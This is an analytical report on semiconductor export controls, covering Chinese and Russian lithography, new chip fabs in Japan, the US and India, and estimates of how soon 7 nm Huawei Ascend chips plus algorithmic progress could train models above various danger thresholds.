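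### Chinese-made immersion scanners

Aishengna also makes China's own immersion machines. Potkin reported in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* (July 2026) that mass production had begun, after the company absorbed teams from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a lithography start-up with links to Huawei. A day earlier, The Information, a technology news outlet, had reported plans for about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, for customers including SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT.

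The 25 domestic machines are far fewer than the 340 from abroad, but 7 nm production doesn't need many scanners. If they performed as well as ASML's, they would be about enough for all of SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026, which would need 24 on the lower estimate. Their performance therefore matters more than their number.

There is very little public evidence on that. Potkin's source said the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. Analysts at JP Morgan wrote that making a handful of tools is different from making tools for high-volume production, "where yield, overlay, throughput and reliability over thousands of wafer runs are what matter". Overlay, which is how accurately each printed layer lines up with the one below, is probably the hardest of the four for multi-patterning. Low throughput would be less of a problem, since a country that wants only a few thousand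 Ascend wafers a month could run more of the slow machines.

SMIC has been testing a Chinese immersion scanner designed for 28 nm chips on 7 nm and possibly 5 nm chips, according to the American Enterprise Institute. If SMIC announced that the test had succeeded, outsiders would find the claim hard to check, because a teardown of a future Kirin chip could measure its wires to within about a nanometre but would not show whose scanner had printed them.

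## New chip plants outside China, with and without foreign tools

SMIC's output depends on both its imported scanners and its engineers' skill in running them. The two effects are hard to separate by looking at SMIC alone, but other countries have had different mixtures of both. Russia can buy neither advanced machines nor the recipes for using them. Japan's Rapidus can buy any machine on the market and has licensed a 2 nm process, but it had never made a chip before. When TSMC builds abroad, it brings both the machines and the experience. The comparison is rough, because these countries also differ in money, customers and industrial base.

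### Russia

Russian companies can make chips at 90 nm, according to heise online's *Chip production*. The leading chipmakers reached that node around 2004. The Russian plants rely on older foreign lithography machines, and one industry consultant estimates that they have 25 to 40 of them.

In 2021 the Zelenograd Nanotechnology Centre, near Moscow, won state contracts to develop a Russian replacement for foreign lithography machines with the Belarusian firm Planar. It finished a 350 nm machine in spring 2025, as VPK.name's *Российский 350-нм фотолитограф оценили в 500 млн рублей* reports. Leading chipmakers used 350 nm in the mid-1990s. The machine exposes 43 wafers an hour, each 200 mm across. An ASML immersion scanner exposes about 14 times as much wafer area per hour.

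It isn't clear that any Russian factory uses the new machine yet. In August 2026 the technology news site CNews wrote that the centre had already delivered one to the chip group Element. A month later, CNews' *Раскрыт покупатель первого российского серийного литографа. Поставка до конца 2026 года* (2026) reported that the first would go in December to a different company, which makes sensors on 100 mm wafers.

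The centre completed a prototype of its next machine, for 130 nm chips, five months late, according to CNews' *Создан опытный образец самого передового в России литографа для производства чипов* (2026). It uses 193 nm light, the same wavelength that SMIC uses to make 7 nm chips. So the laser's wavelength is only a small part of the problem, and most of the gap lies in the lenses, the stages and the experience of running them.

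The small Russian market adds to the cost of each machine. The consultant expects Russian fabs to need 15 to 25 machines by the early 2030s. Spread over that many machines, the government's 5.7 billion roubles of development spending comes to between 228 million and 380 million roubles each, adding 40 to 70 percent to the 542 million roubles that the machine itself costs.

Russia's chipmaking plans are far more ambitious than its results. In June 2026, *В России планируют производство 28-нанометровых чипов* (Dexter, 2026) described a plant that would start at 55 to 40 nm and reach 28 nm five years later. In October, the new state-backed United Microelectronics Company planned a fab for chips down to 14 nm, to be completed by 2036. *В России появится завод по производству 14-нанометровых процессоров* (2026) gives an industry estimate of $10 billion for the fab and names access to equipment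 as the main obstacle.

The Russian Academy of Sciences also has an EUV roadmap. Its machines would use a wavelength of 11.2 nm instead of 13.5, and xenon instead of tin, which avoids the debris that dirties ASML's collectors. The first is due by 2028 and the last, for chips below 10 nm, by 2036, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia outlines EUV litho chipmaking tool roadmap through 2037*. No company uses 11.2 nm light, so Russia would need its own mirrors and photoresist. The first machine would print fields of at most 3 by 3 mm, so a logic die the size of the Ascend 950's would take about 45 fields stitched together. MForum.ru's *Микроэлектроника* (2026) found that in May 2026 the work was still closer to research than to product development.

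Russia's lag in chipmaking is weaker evidence about the effect of export controls than it looks. Soviet microprocessors were about five years behind American ones in 1985, and Russia is now two decades behind in manufacturing, even though it could buy older Western tools fairly freely for much of the time in between. Its industry had too little money and too few customers to keep up, so the gap would probably be wide even if nobody had tightened the controls after the invasion of Ukraine.

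### Rapidus

Eight Japanese companies set up Rapidus in 2022 to make 2 nm chips on the northern island of Hokkaido. Its process comes from IBM, which had announced a 2 nm chip the year before. Rapidus sent more than 150 engineers to IBM's research site in Albany, New York, to learn the process.

Rapidus completed the early stages quickly, going from an empty site to a working 2 nm transistor in 22 months. It broke ground in September 2023, ASML delivered an EUV scanner in December 2024, and the first transistors worked in July 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (2026). Bloomberg's *Japan Inches Toward AI Goals With Rapidus’ First Chip Prototype* (2025) reports that Rapidus's chief executive, Atsuyoshi Koike, did not disclose how many chips worked.

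The next step is SRAM, the fast memory built into every processor. An SRAM cell usually has six transistors, and chipmakers test a new process on large blocks of identical cells to expose rare faults. A 256-megabit block has about 268 million cells, and nearly all of them have to work. Without spare cells, half the blocks will work only if at most about one cell in 390 million fails. A few good transistors are therefore very weak evidence that a process is ready.

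Rapidus missed its target of having working SRAM cells by summer 2026, and its engineers were struggling to keep dust out of the cleanroom, according to unnamed sources in a Bloomberg report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*. Tom's Hardware infers a yield of zero, but Bloomberg's report didn't specify whether single cells or only large blocks were failing. The account may be partly wrong, and Rapidus won't discuss technical details. Koike told Reuters in early October that preparations were on schedule, as Khaleej Times' *Japan's $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers* (2026) reports, but he was trying to win customers at the time.

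Rapidus still aims to start mass production between October 2027 and March 2028, which looks optimistic given TSMC's history. For its own 2 nm process, TSMC reported a yield on 256-megabit SRAM above 50 percent in April 2023, above 80 percent a year later and above 90 percent in May 2025. It started volume production late that year, about two and a half years after the first figure. If Rapidus reached 50 percent in early 2027 and then moved at TSMC's pace, it would start in mid-2029. It could start sooner with a low yield, but its customers would have to accept the cost.

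By February 2026 Rapidus was in talks with more than 60 companies and had given price estimates to about ten, but by July none had committed to a large order. One executive explained the hesitation to Reuters: "If it didn't work out, we couldn't go back to TSMC". TSMC's main advantage here is its customers' trust, which Rapidus can't gain by licensing technology from IBM.

Money is less of a problem as long as the Japanese government keeps paying. Rapidus needs about ¥5 trillion ($32 billion) to reach stable 2 nm production. The government plans to provide ¥2.9 trillion, and private companies had put in less than ¥170 billion in the February funding round, which leaves a gap of nearly ¥2 trillion. According to Jiji Press' *Japan’s Rapidus May Start Building 2nd Chip Plant in FY 2027* (2025), the government intends to guarantee more than ¥2 trillion of bank loans, which would just about cover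 the gap.

### TSMC's plants in Arizona and Japan

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020, with a budget of $12 billion and production planned for 2024. Construction began in 2021. In 2023 TSMC postponed production to 2025 because it could not find enough skilled workers to install the equipment, and it sent experienced technicians from Taiwan. Volume production at 4 nm began in late 2024, with yields TSMC described as comparable to those in Taiwan.

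TSMC's Arizona fab is the best evidence that experience matters separately from machines. It had a new workforce in a country where TSMC had never run an advanced plant, yet it matched the yields of the company's existing fabs almost at once. TSMC already knew how to run the process and could send people who had fixed the same faults before. Rapidus has newer machines and a process licensed from IBM, but IBM doesn't mass-produce 2 nm chips, so it could not pass on experience of doing so.

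TSMC's plant in Kumamoto, in southern Japan, was faster still. Construction started in April 2022 and mass production in December 2024, at nodes between 28 and 12 nm. TSMC began building a second Kumamoto fab in 2025 and has since changed its planned node to 4 nm and then to 3 nm, with production due around 2028.

### Intel and Samsung

Intel could have bought EUV machines as early as anyone, but it chose to make its 10 nm process, which is roughly as dense as TSMC's 7 nm, with immersion scanners and quadruple patterning. It planned the process for about 2016 and didn't ship it in volume until 2019. Intel was one of the world's most experienced chipmakers and had unrestricted access to tools and servicing, yet it lost about three years to the kind of multi-patterning that SMIC now depends on. Intel first sold processors made with EUV in 2023.

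Intel caught up on the node in late 2025, when it began volume production of 18A, its 2 nm-class process, but it mostly makes its own products. In July 2025 it warned investors that it might stop developing its next process, 14A, if it couldn't find a large outside customer. TrendForce relayed a report in November 2025 that 14A was nearly a year ahead of schedule. That is encouraging about the engineering but doesn't show that anyone had ordered chips.

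Samsung's problem is similar. It started making 2 nm chips in 2025, the same year as TSMC, yet its share of contract chipmaking fell from 7 percent, in a TrendForce count that Asia Times cited in December 2025, to 5.9 percent by the second quarter of 2026. In 2021 Samsung announced a $17 billion fab in Taylor, Texas, that it planned to open in 2024. It put off the opening while it looked for customers, a delay that had nothing to do with access to tools. In July 2025 it signed a $16.5 billion contract to make chips for Tesla there.

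### India's first large fab

In 2022 the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn and the Indian mining group Vedanta agreed to build a $19.5 billion chip and display venture in India. Foxconn withdrew in July 2023, after the partners reportedly failed to find a chipmaker willing to license its process. No government had stopped them from buying machines for the older nodes they planned to use.

Tata Electronics signed a deal with Powerchip, a Taiwanese maker of older chips, to supply the process and train the staff for a fab in Dholera, Gujarat. The fab is to cost about $11 billion, and India's central government agreed to pay half. It is to make up to 50,000 wafers a month at 28 nm and older nodes. Construction started in March 2024, and the government expected the first chips in December 2026.

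### How long a newcomer takes

| Plant | Construction starts | Volume production | Finest node | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Kumamoto, first fab | April 2022 | December 2024, after 32 months | 12 nm | About $9 billion |
| TSMC, Arizona, first fab | April 2021 | Late 2024, after about 43 months | 4 nm | $12 billion when announced |
| Rapidus, Hokkaido | September 2023 | Planned for October 2027 to March 2028, after 49 to 54 months | 2 nm | About $32 billion |
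| Tata and Powerchip, Dholera | March 2024 | First chips planned for December 2026, after 33 months | 28 nm | About $11 billion |
| United Microelectronics Company, Russia | Preparation from 2027 | Fab complete by 2036 | 14 nm | About $10 billion |

An experienced company seems to need about three years to build and start an advanced fab abroad. A newcomer that can buy everything it needs takes at least five years from its founding if Rapidus meets its target, and about seven if improving yield takes as long as it did at TSMC. Only one company with no manufacturing record has tried to start at the leading edge, so the five-to-seven-year range could be too low or too high.

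For China, the more useful comparison is the time between receiving an EUV machine and starting volume production. Rapidus planned about three years for this, but four and a half looks more likely. ASML built and serviced its scanner, and IBM had already shown that the process could work. A Chinese fab with a new domestic EUV machine would have neither advantage. But SMIC has run 7 nm production for years, already has customers waiting, and could develop much of the process while the machine's builders were still improving it. China would therefore probably need several years to go from a working domestic EUV machine to useful numbers of EUV-made chips.

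### Do more allied fabs weaken joint control?

Control over chipmaking equipment barely changes when allies build fabs. Rapidus, Intel, Samsung and Tata buy from the same American, Dutch and Japanese toolmakers as TSMC, so the same three governments decide who gets the machines. The new orders may strengthen that control, since a toolmaker with more customers in allied countries has less to lose from refusing Chinese customers.

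New plants outside China make finished chips somewhat harder to control. Washington can forbid any fab that uses American equipment to supply Huawei, as it did with TSMC in 2020, but someone still has to notice when an order comes from a front company. TSMC made millions of dies that ended up with Huawei, even though it had plenty of legitimate business. A subsidised fab with empty production lines has more reason to accept orders without checking who the real customer is. Tokyo has some protection against this at Rapidus, where it holds a golden share that lets it veto technology partnerships and share transfers.

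Know-how can also leak between allies. In 2025, prosecutors in Taiwan charged people over the theft of TSMC's 2 nm secrets, which were reportedly meant for Rapidus. A Japanese official played down the matter, and nobody has shown that the theft affected Rapidus's process. Each new leading-edge fab also trains hundreds more engineers whom Chinese companies could try to recruit.

The strongest argument that more fabs help is the allies' dependence on Taiwan. TSMC makes almost all of Nvidia's chips, mostly in Taiwan, so a blockade would cut off the allies' supply of new AI chips while SMIC's lines kept running. Fabs in Arizona and Japan limit that risk only if the rest of the supply chain also moves out of Taiwan. When Nvidia celebrated its first Arizona-made AI wafer in October 2025, the chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

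Neither India nor Russia takes part in the joint controls on China. India depends on allied suppliers for its tools, so those suppliers can attach conditions to the machines in Dholera. Russia can't buy from them, which makes it an obvious customer for Chinese lithography machines once China has enough to export. Russian fabs would then give Chinese toolmakers some of the outside testing they now lack, though mostly at old nodes, where the toolmakers would learn little about 7 nm.

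## When older chip processes are good enough to train dangerous models

SMIC already makes 7 nm chips without EUV, so controls on lithography only prevent what can't be done with those chips. Training a large AI model on them takes more chips and more electricity than newer chips would, and it is harder to keep the chips working together. These extra requirements are fairly easy to estimate, but the amount of computing needed for a dangerous model is much less certain, and it keeps falling.

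### What a newer node adds

A newer node uses less energy per operation, because smaller transistors need less charge to switch. It also fits more arithmetic units on the same area of silicon.

Most of the other gains come from design. Older AI chips did arithmetic on 32-bit numbers, while newer ones use 16, 8 or even 4 bits, so several small multipliers fit where one large one used to be. Designers have also added instructions that perform a block of multiplications at once, which saves the energy of fetching a separate instruction for each. A 7 nm fab can make chips with all of these features.

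In Hot Chips' *Keynote NVIDIA Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, divided up the roughly thousandfold gain in the speed of a single Nvidia chip over ten years. He credited shorter number formats with a factor of 16, more complex instructions with 12.5, and the move from 28 nm to 5 nm with only 2.5. The remaining factor of 2 came from sparsity, which means skipping multiplications by zero:

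16 × 12.5 × 2.5 × 2 = 1,000

This split probably gives the node too little credit. Nvidia's 2012 chip had about 7 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion, and many of the extra transistors went into the units that run the new instructions. Dally may also be inclined to credit design, since he works for Nvidia, which designs chips and pays another company to make them. But Nvidia's products support his general point. The speeds in the table exclude sparsity and are for 16-bit arithmetic on the first two chips and 8-bit on the rest.

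| Accelerator | Year | Node | Trillion operations a second | Transistors | Maximum power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia P100 | 2016 | 16 nm | 21 | 15 billion | 300 W |
| Nvidia V100 | 2017 | 12 nm | 125 | 21 billion | 300 W |
| Nvidia RTX 8000 | 2018 | 12 nm | 261 | 19 billion | 260 W |
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 7 nm | 624 | 54 billion | 400 W |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 5 nm class | 2,000 | 80 billion | 700 W |
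| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 2026 | 7 nm class | 1,000 | – | – |
| Nvidia R200 | 2026 | 3 nm | 17,500 | 336 billion | – |

Nvidia made its chips 12 times faster between 2016 and 2018 with hardly any change in transistor density, since the 12 nm process was a minor revision of 16 nm. Moving from 7 nm to 5 nm tripled the speed and cut the energy per operation by a factor of 1.8, but some of those gains also came from design.

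The Ascend 950DT is four years newer than the H100 and has almost the same total die area, but it is half as fast. That gap reflects both the older node and any difference in design skill, so the older node alone probably accounts for less than a factor of two.

The gap with Nvidia's newest chip, the R200, is much wider. Khan's rule of thumb is that density doubles with each node, which accounts for at most a factor of four between 7 nm and 3 nm. The R200 also has about twice as much silicon, which leaves about a factor of two to be explained by design.

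Memory and networking depend less on the node. Huawei's 950DT has 4 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, against 19.2 for Nvidia's R200, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Its links to other chips are much closer to the R200's in speed, at 2 terabytes a second against 3, and faster than those of the B300, Nvidia's 2025 chip. Huawei is relying on these links to make up for its slow chips. Its next system will join up to 15,488 accelerators, according to TechRadar's *Huawei Ascend 960 SuperPoD aims to surpass Nvidia AI hardware in China*.

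Huawei plans for its best training chip to reach 7,200 trillion 8-bit operations a second in 2029, less than half the speed of the R200 that Nvidia is due to ship in 2026.

### A run the size of Grok 4

Developers measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The largest known run is Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025. Epoch AI puts it at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but with significant uncertainty, because xAI's public statements are vague. A run's size determines how many chips it needs:

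chips = total FLOP ÷ (chip speed × share of that speed in use × seconds)

Take a 7 nm chip that does 8 × 10^14 operations a second, runs at 30 percent of that speed on average and has 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, to finish. A run the size of Grok 4 then needs about 241,000 chips. With the speeds of actual Huawei chips, the answer changes as follows:

| Chip | Operations a second | Chips needed for 100 days |
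|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C, 16-bit | 7.5 × 10^14 | 257,000 |
| Ascend 950DT, 8-bit | 10^15 | 193,000 |
| Ascend 950DT, 16-bit, if half as fast | 5 × 10^14 | 386,000 |

The speed used for the 910C is at the low end of published figures, and the 950DT's is Huawei's own specification. Developers can do much of a training run in 8-bit arithmetic but usually keep some of it at 16 bits for accuracy, so the number of 950DTs needed would be between the last two rows.

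The 30 percent figure is an important assumption. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, which implies that the chips averaged 57 percent of their peak 16-bit speed. A Chinese developer that matched this would need about half as many chips as one at 30 percent.

DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, plans to put at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*. It plans to use them to run models, not train them. If it used them all for training, in 8-bit arithmetic and at 30 percent of full speed, they would complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 120 days.

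Electricity would not be much of an obstacle. Huawei's system of 384 linked 910Cs reportedly draws about 560 kilowatts, or 1.5 kilowatts a chip. With a fifth more for cooling, 257,000 chips would draw about 450 megawatts, well under half the capacity of the largest AI data centre that Epoch AI lists. If the average draw is three-quarters of the maximum, as Epoch AI assumes for Grok 4, the run would use about 810 gigawatt-hours, compared with 310 for Grok 4. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, the extra 500 gigawatt-hours would cost $40 million, while Epoch AI estimates that the whole Grok 4 run cost $490 million.

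SMIC could also make the logic dies quickly. At a 40 percent yield, a wafer gives about 57 good 950DT dies, so 193,000 accelerators with two dies each would take about 6,800 wafers. The 910C has larger dies and a lower yield, so 257,000 of those accelerators would take about 29,000 wafers, or about two weeks of SMIC's estimated 7 nm capacity in 2026.

Memory is a tighter limit, as it is for Ascend production generally. The 193,000 accelerators would be about 60 percent of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so a developer could attempt the run only if most of the year's best Chinese training chips went to one customer.

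A developer also needs chips for much more than the final training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* reports that OpenAI's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The 2025 figure is about 18 times the estimated cost of the Grok 4 run. The comparison mixes two companies, but it suggests that a country with just enough chips for one big run would have far fewer than a leading AI laboratory needs.

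No one has publicly shown that 193,000 Ascends can train a single model together. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s, faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about every three hours. If Ascend runs were interrupted at the same rate per chip, a run on 193,000 of them would stop about every 16 minutes. Developers can save their progress often and swap in spare chips, but this is difficult engineering, and it gets harder with the extra chips that an older process requires.

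### What developers have trained on Chinese chips

Huawei has trained several large language models on its own Ascend accelerators. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes one with 135 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns during training. Huawei used 8,192 Ascends to train it on 13.2 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Epoch AI estimates that training took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about 1/45 as much as Grok 4. The engineers changed the model's design to get rid of loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the model's error rate during training. Models with many layers can have this problem on any hardware, so the spikes are weak evidence against the Ascend.

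*Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) is more informative about the chips. It describes a model with 718 billion parameters that Huawei trained on about 6,000 Ascend chips. The model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its parts and so needs less arithmetic than a dense model of the same size. To reach 30 percent of the chips' peak speed, the engineers had to reduce the time chips spent waiting for data from each other and make better use of each chip's memory. This result supports the 30 percent used in the example above, though at about a fortieth of the scale.

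China Telecom, a state-owned phone company, has since trained a 285-billion-parameter model, Xing4.1-Preview, on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs. It used no Nvidia hardware or software at any stage, according to Faisal's *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips* (2026). The model activates only about 17 billion parameters for each token. China Telecom's researchers redesigned its architecture to suit the 910C, according to Radar Digital's *China Telecom trains 285B AI with Huawei chips* (2026). A developer can do this for one model, but the need for a redesign means that methods developed on Nvidia chips may not transfer to Ascends without extra work.

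In June 2026 the Shenzhen government announced that a Huawei-led team had used 1,000 Ascend 910Cs to post-train a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training adjusts an already trained model to follow instructions or reason better, so the announcement is little evidence of whether Ascends could have handled pre-training, the much larger first stage.

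All of these accounts come from Huawei, a state-owned company or a local government, all of which benefit from showing that Chinese chips work. The behaviour of Chinese developers who can choose their chips is probably better evidence. DeepSeek reportedly tried to train a model on Ascends in 2025 and went back to Nvidia after persistent technical problems. In September 2026 The Straits Times reported that leading Chinese laboratories still relied largely on Nvidia chips for training but used more domestic chips to run the finished models. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) draws the same contrast.

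Software explains part of the preference. Most AI code is written for Nvidia's CUDA software, and Huawei has its own equivalent, CANN. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) studied how well Ascends run large models with a popular open-source program. The Ascend version rewrites or replaces large parts of the original and matches only some of the features available on Nvidia chips, depending on the release. Huawei is trying to shorten the learning process for others. In September 2026 it published the code it had used to pre-train and post-train another of its models, according to TechNode's *Huawei open-sources openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code* (2026).

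TSMC, not SMIC, made many of the dies in the 910Cs, but it made them at 7 nm, so these models are still good evidence of what 7 nm chips can do.

Huawei says its trials of the 950DT chip have gone well and expects many Chinese developers to start training on it in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap*. The company advertises a system of 8,192 of these chips, but the version it showed in July 2026 had 1,024.

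### How falling requirements close a gap

Suppose a training run needs K times as much computing as a rival has. The rival's computing power grows g-fold every year, and better algorithms cut the requirement a-fold every year. After t years the rival's computing power is g^t times what it was, and the requirement has shrunk by a^t. The rival can therefore do the run when (g × a)^t = K, which gives

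t = ln K ÷ (ln g + ln a)

With K = 100, g = 2 and a = 3, the gap closes in 2.6 years. Without progress in algorithms, it would take 6.6 years. The formula applies to a fixed threshold and does not measure whether the rival is catching up with the leader.

The value of a is hard to measure. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses over 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the computing needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months (95 percent confidence interval: 5 to 14 months), which is close to a threefold reduction each year. The study covers only pre-training, so it misses later gains from post-training.

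Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models that had taken different tests on a single scale, which let them include newer models. Their main estimate is sixfold a year, but other methods on similar data gave them tenfold and twentyfold.

The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The paper estimates how fast the training computing needed to reach a given score on an index of ten benchmarks falls. For each score, it tracks the models that reached it with less training computing than any model before them. The median fall across scores was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Results for individual scores ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, so any one of them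 should be treated with caution. MIRI expected a 20-fold fall over the next year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a reader objected that two unusually inefficient models were behind the result. The reader withdrew the point after the author excluded both models and got a weighted average of 44× per year and an unchanged median of 16×. The reader still thought the method overstated progress, because developers increasingly tune models to the benchmarks and because newer "reasoning" models do more of their computing while answering, which a count of training compute leaves out. But the reader and the author both thought the training compute needed to reach one particular score was likely to fall roughly 13-fold over the following year.

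These are the years needed to close a hundredfold gap under each estimate:

| Estimate | Yearly fall in computing needed (a) | Years if the rival's computing doubles annually | Years if it does not grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| No progress in algorithms | 1 | 6.6 | Never |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
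| MIRI, median | 16 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The wait changes much less than the estimates of a do, because a appears only as a logarithm. Raising a from 3 to 60 shortens the wait from about 31 months to 12. The last column may matter more for chip policy. Even if controls stopped all growth in the rival's computing power, a hundredfold gap would close in about four years at the slowest of these positive rates.

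### Which estimate applies to a rival

The guess of a tenfold efficiency gain each year comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which gives an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50 and calls the existing evidence "pretty shoddy". It also gives a reason to doubt the guess. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times more efficient than OpenAI's GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, but the two models' algorithms don't look different enough for that.

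One explanation is that much of the gain comes from better training data. Developers now filter their data heavily and often train on text written by a stronger model, a method called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of its parent model's abilities and took 3 percent as much computing power to train.

Distillation helps a follower much more than a leader, because the model being trained needs a stronger one to learn from. The MIRI analysis is explicitly about catching up, so its figures are relevant to a rival that can query the leader's models or download published ones. If leading companies stopped publishing models and blocked bulk queries, the rival would probably be nearer the lower estimates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that three sources agree that algorithms improve threefold to fourfold a year. But one is a guess by Dario Amodei,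 the head of Anthropic, and another is inferred from the falling prices of AI models.

The other explanation is that some improvements work better in larger runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested this by training small models with older and newer methods. With 10^15 FLOP, the newer methods together made training about 8 times more efficient. Extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, the gain is over 20,000-fold, or about 2.2-fold a year. With that value, a hundredfold gap takes 3.1 years to close. The extrapolation covers five orders of magnitude, so it could easily be wrong. If it is right, a country limited to small runs will benefit less from published methods than these formulas assume, so restricting its computing power slows its progress both directly and by making those methods less useful to it.

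These estimates are better evidence that the requirement falls several-fold a year than they are of the exact rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, and a government that planned on a twofold fall would be taking a considerable risk.

### The leader benefits too

Efficiency gains also help whoever has the most computing power. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) treat a model's performance as a function of the money spent on training it. Better chips and algorithms raise performance at every level of spending. More people can then afford a model of any given quality (the "access effect"). For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Everyone can also train a better model for the same money (the "performance effect"),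 so the biggest spenders keep reaching new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, while older capabilities spread.

In the example with K = 100, suppose the leader is at the threshold today. The computing used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If that continues and efficiency improves threefold a year, the leader's effective computing power grows 15-fold a year. When the rival reaches the threshold 2.6 years later, the leader's advantage will have grown from 100-fold to about 1,000-fold, even though the rival will then have the capability that the controls were supposed to deny it.

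Pilz and colleagues think the leader can use this advantage for defence, for example by using a stronger model to find and fix software flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. They say the advantage shrinks on tasks with a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, have been over 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so extra computing adds almost no accuracy and everyone else catches up. Other tasks may favour the attacker. Even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one.

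Whether their argument reassures a government depends on whether the harm is limited and whether anyone can defend against it. A thousandfold lead helps a great deal against hackers but perhaps very little against an engineered pathogen. Against a pathogen, the controls mainly provide time to prepare, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. That time is between one year and a little over four, based on the estimates in the table.

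Computing power also determines how many copies of a model its owner can run. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token. At 10 percent of their peak speed, the 193,000 Ascends that trained it could produce nearly 100 million tokens a second. That is enough to run almost five million copies at 20 tokens a second each, which is faster than most people read.

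A country with 7 nm chips could run a very large number of copies of a dangerous model, though the leader could run many more. Nvidia's 2026 output has about 26 times the computing power of Huawei's. The leader's copies may also be cheaper to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that spending 10 to 100 times more on training can cut the cost of using a model about tenfold. A rival that had only just managed to train a dangerous model could not afford that extra training.

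### What counts as dangerous

Some harmful uses of AI need very little computing. Pilz and colleagues note that training AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP. One Ascend 950DT chip running at 30 percent of its peak speed would finish in four days. Similar programs could help someone design biological weapons, and no limit on lithography would stop a country from training them, because chips made with processes far older than 7 nm would be enough.

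General-purpose models need far more computing. Legislators have used training computing as a rough marker of danger, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 public models at or above that level, including Pangu Ultra, which Huawei trained on its own chips. None of them has caused a catastrophe, so the threshold for the worst harms is probably higher. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

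The table applies the gap formula to several possible thresholds. It assumes that the rival starts with 320,000 Ascend 950DTs, Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output in 2026. Running at 30 percent of their 8-bit speed for 100 days, these chips could do about 8 × 10^26 FLOP. The table also assumes that the rival's computing power then doubles every year.

| Computing a dangerous model needs with today's methods | K | Years if a = 3 | Years if a = 10 |
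|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the size of Grok 4 | Under 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10^28 FLOP | 12 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 10^29 FLOP | 120 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 10^30 FLOP | 1,200 | 4.0 | 2.4 |

These estimates are optimistic for the rival because they assume it can gather all its best chips in one place, make them work together and immediately learn the latest methods. Even so, the table suggests that a ban on EUV would keep China below a threshold for decades only if the threshold is enormous or progress in algorithms nearly stops. If that progress did stop and the rival's computing power only doubled each year, the rival would still reach 10^30 FLOP in about ten years.

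A government may instead worry about falling behind. A model is then dangerous only if it is better than the other side's, and the formula no longer applies. Algorithmic trading already works this way, since traders with a small advantage in speed can take most of the profit, and some kinds of military competition might too. If the leader's computing grows fivefold a year and the rival's twofold, the rival never catches up, and older nodes are not good enough. Control over lithography could matter most and longest here, provided the leader can keep increasing its spending at that rate.

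A model could also be dangerous because of the scale at which it runs, for example if it does AI research or carries out thousands of cyberattacks at once. Such uses require enough computing power to train the model and to run many copies of it. A rival with 7 nm chips might train the model several years before it could run as many copies as the leader, and that delay could decide a contest over research speed.

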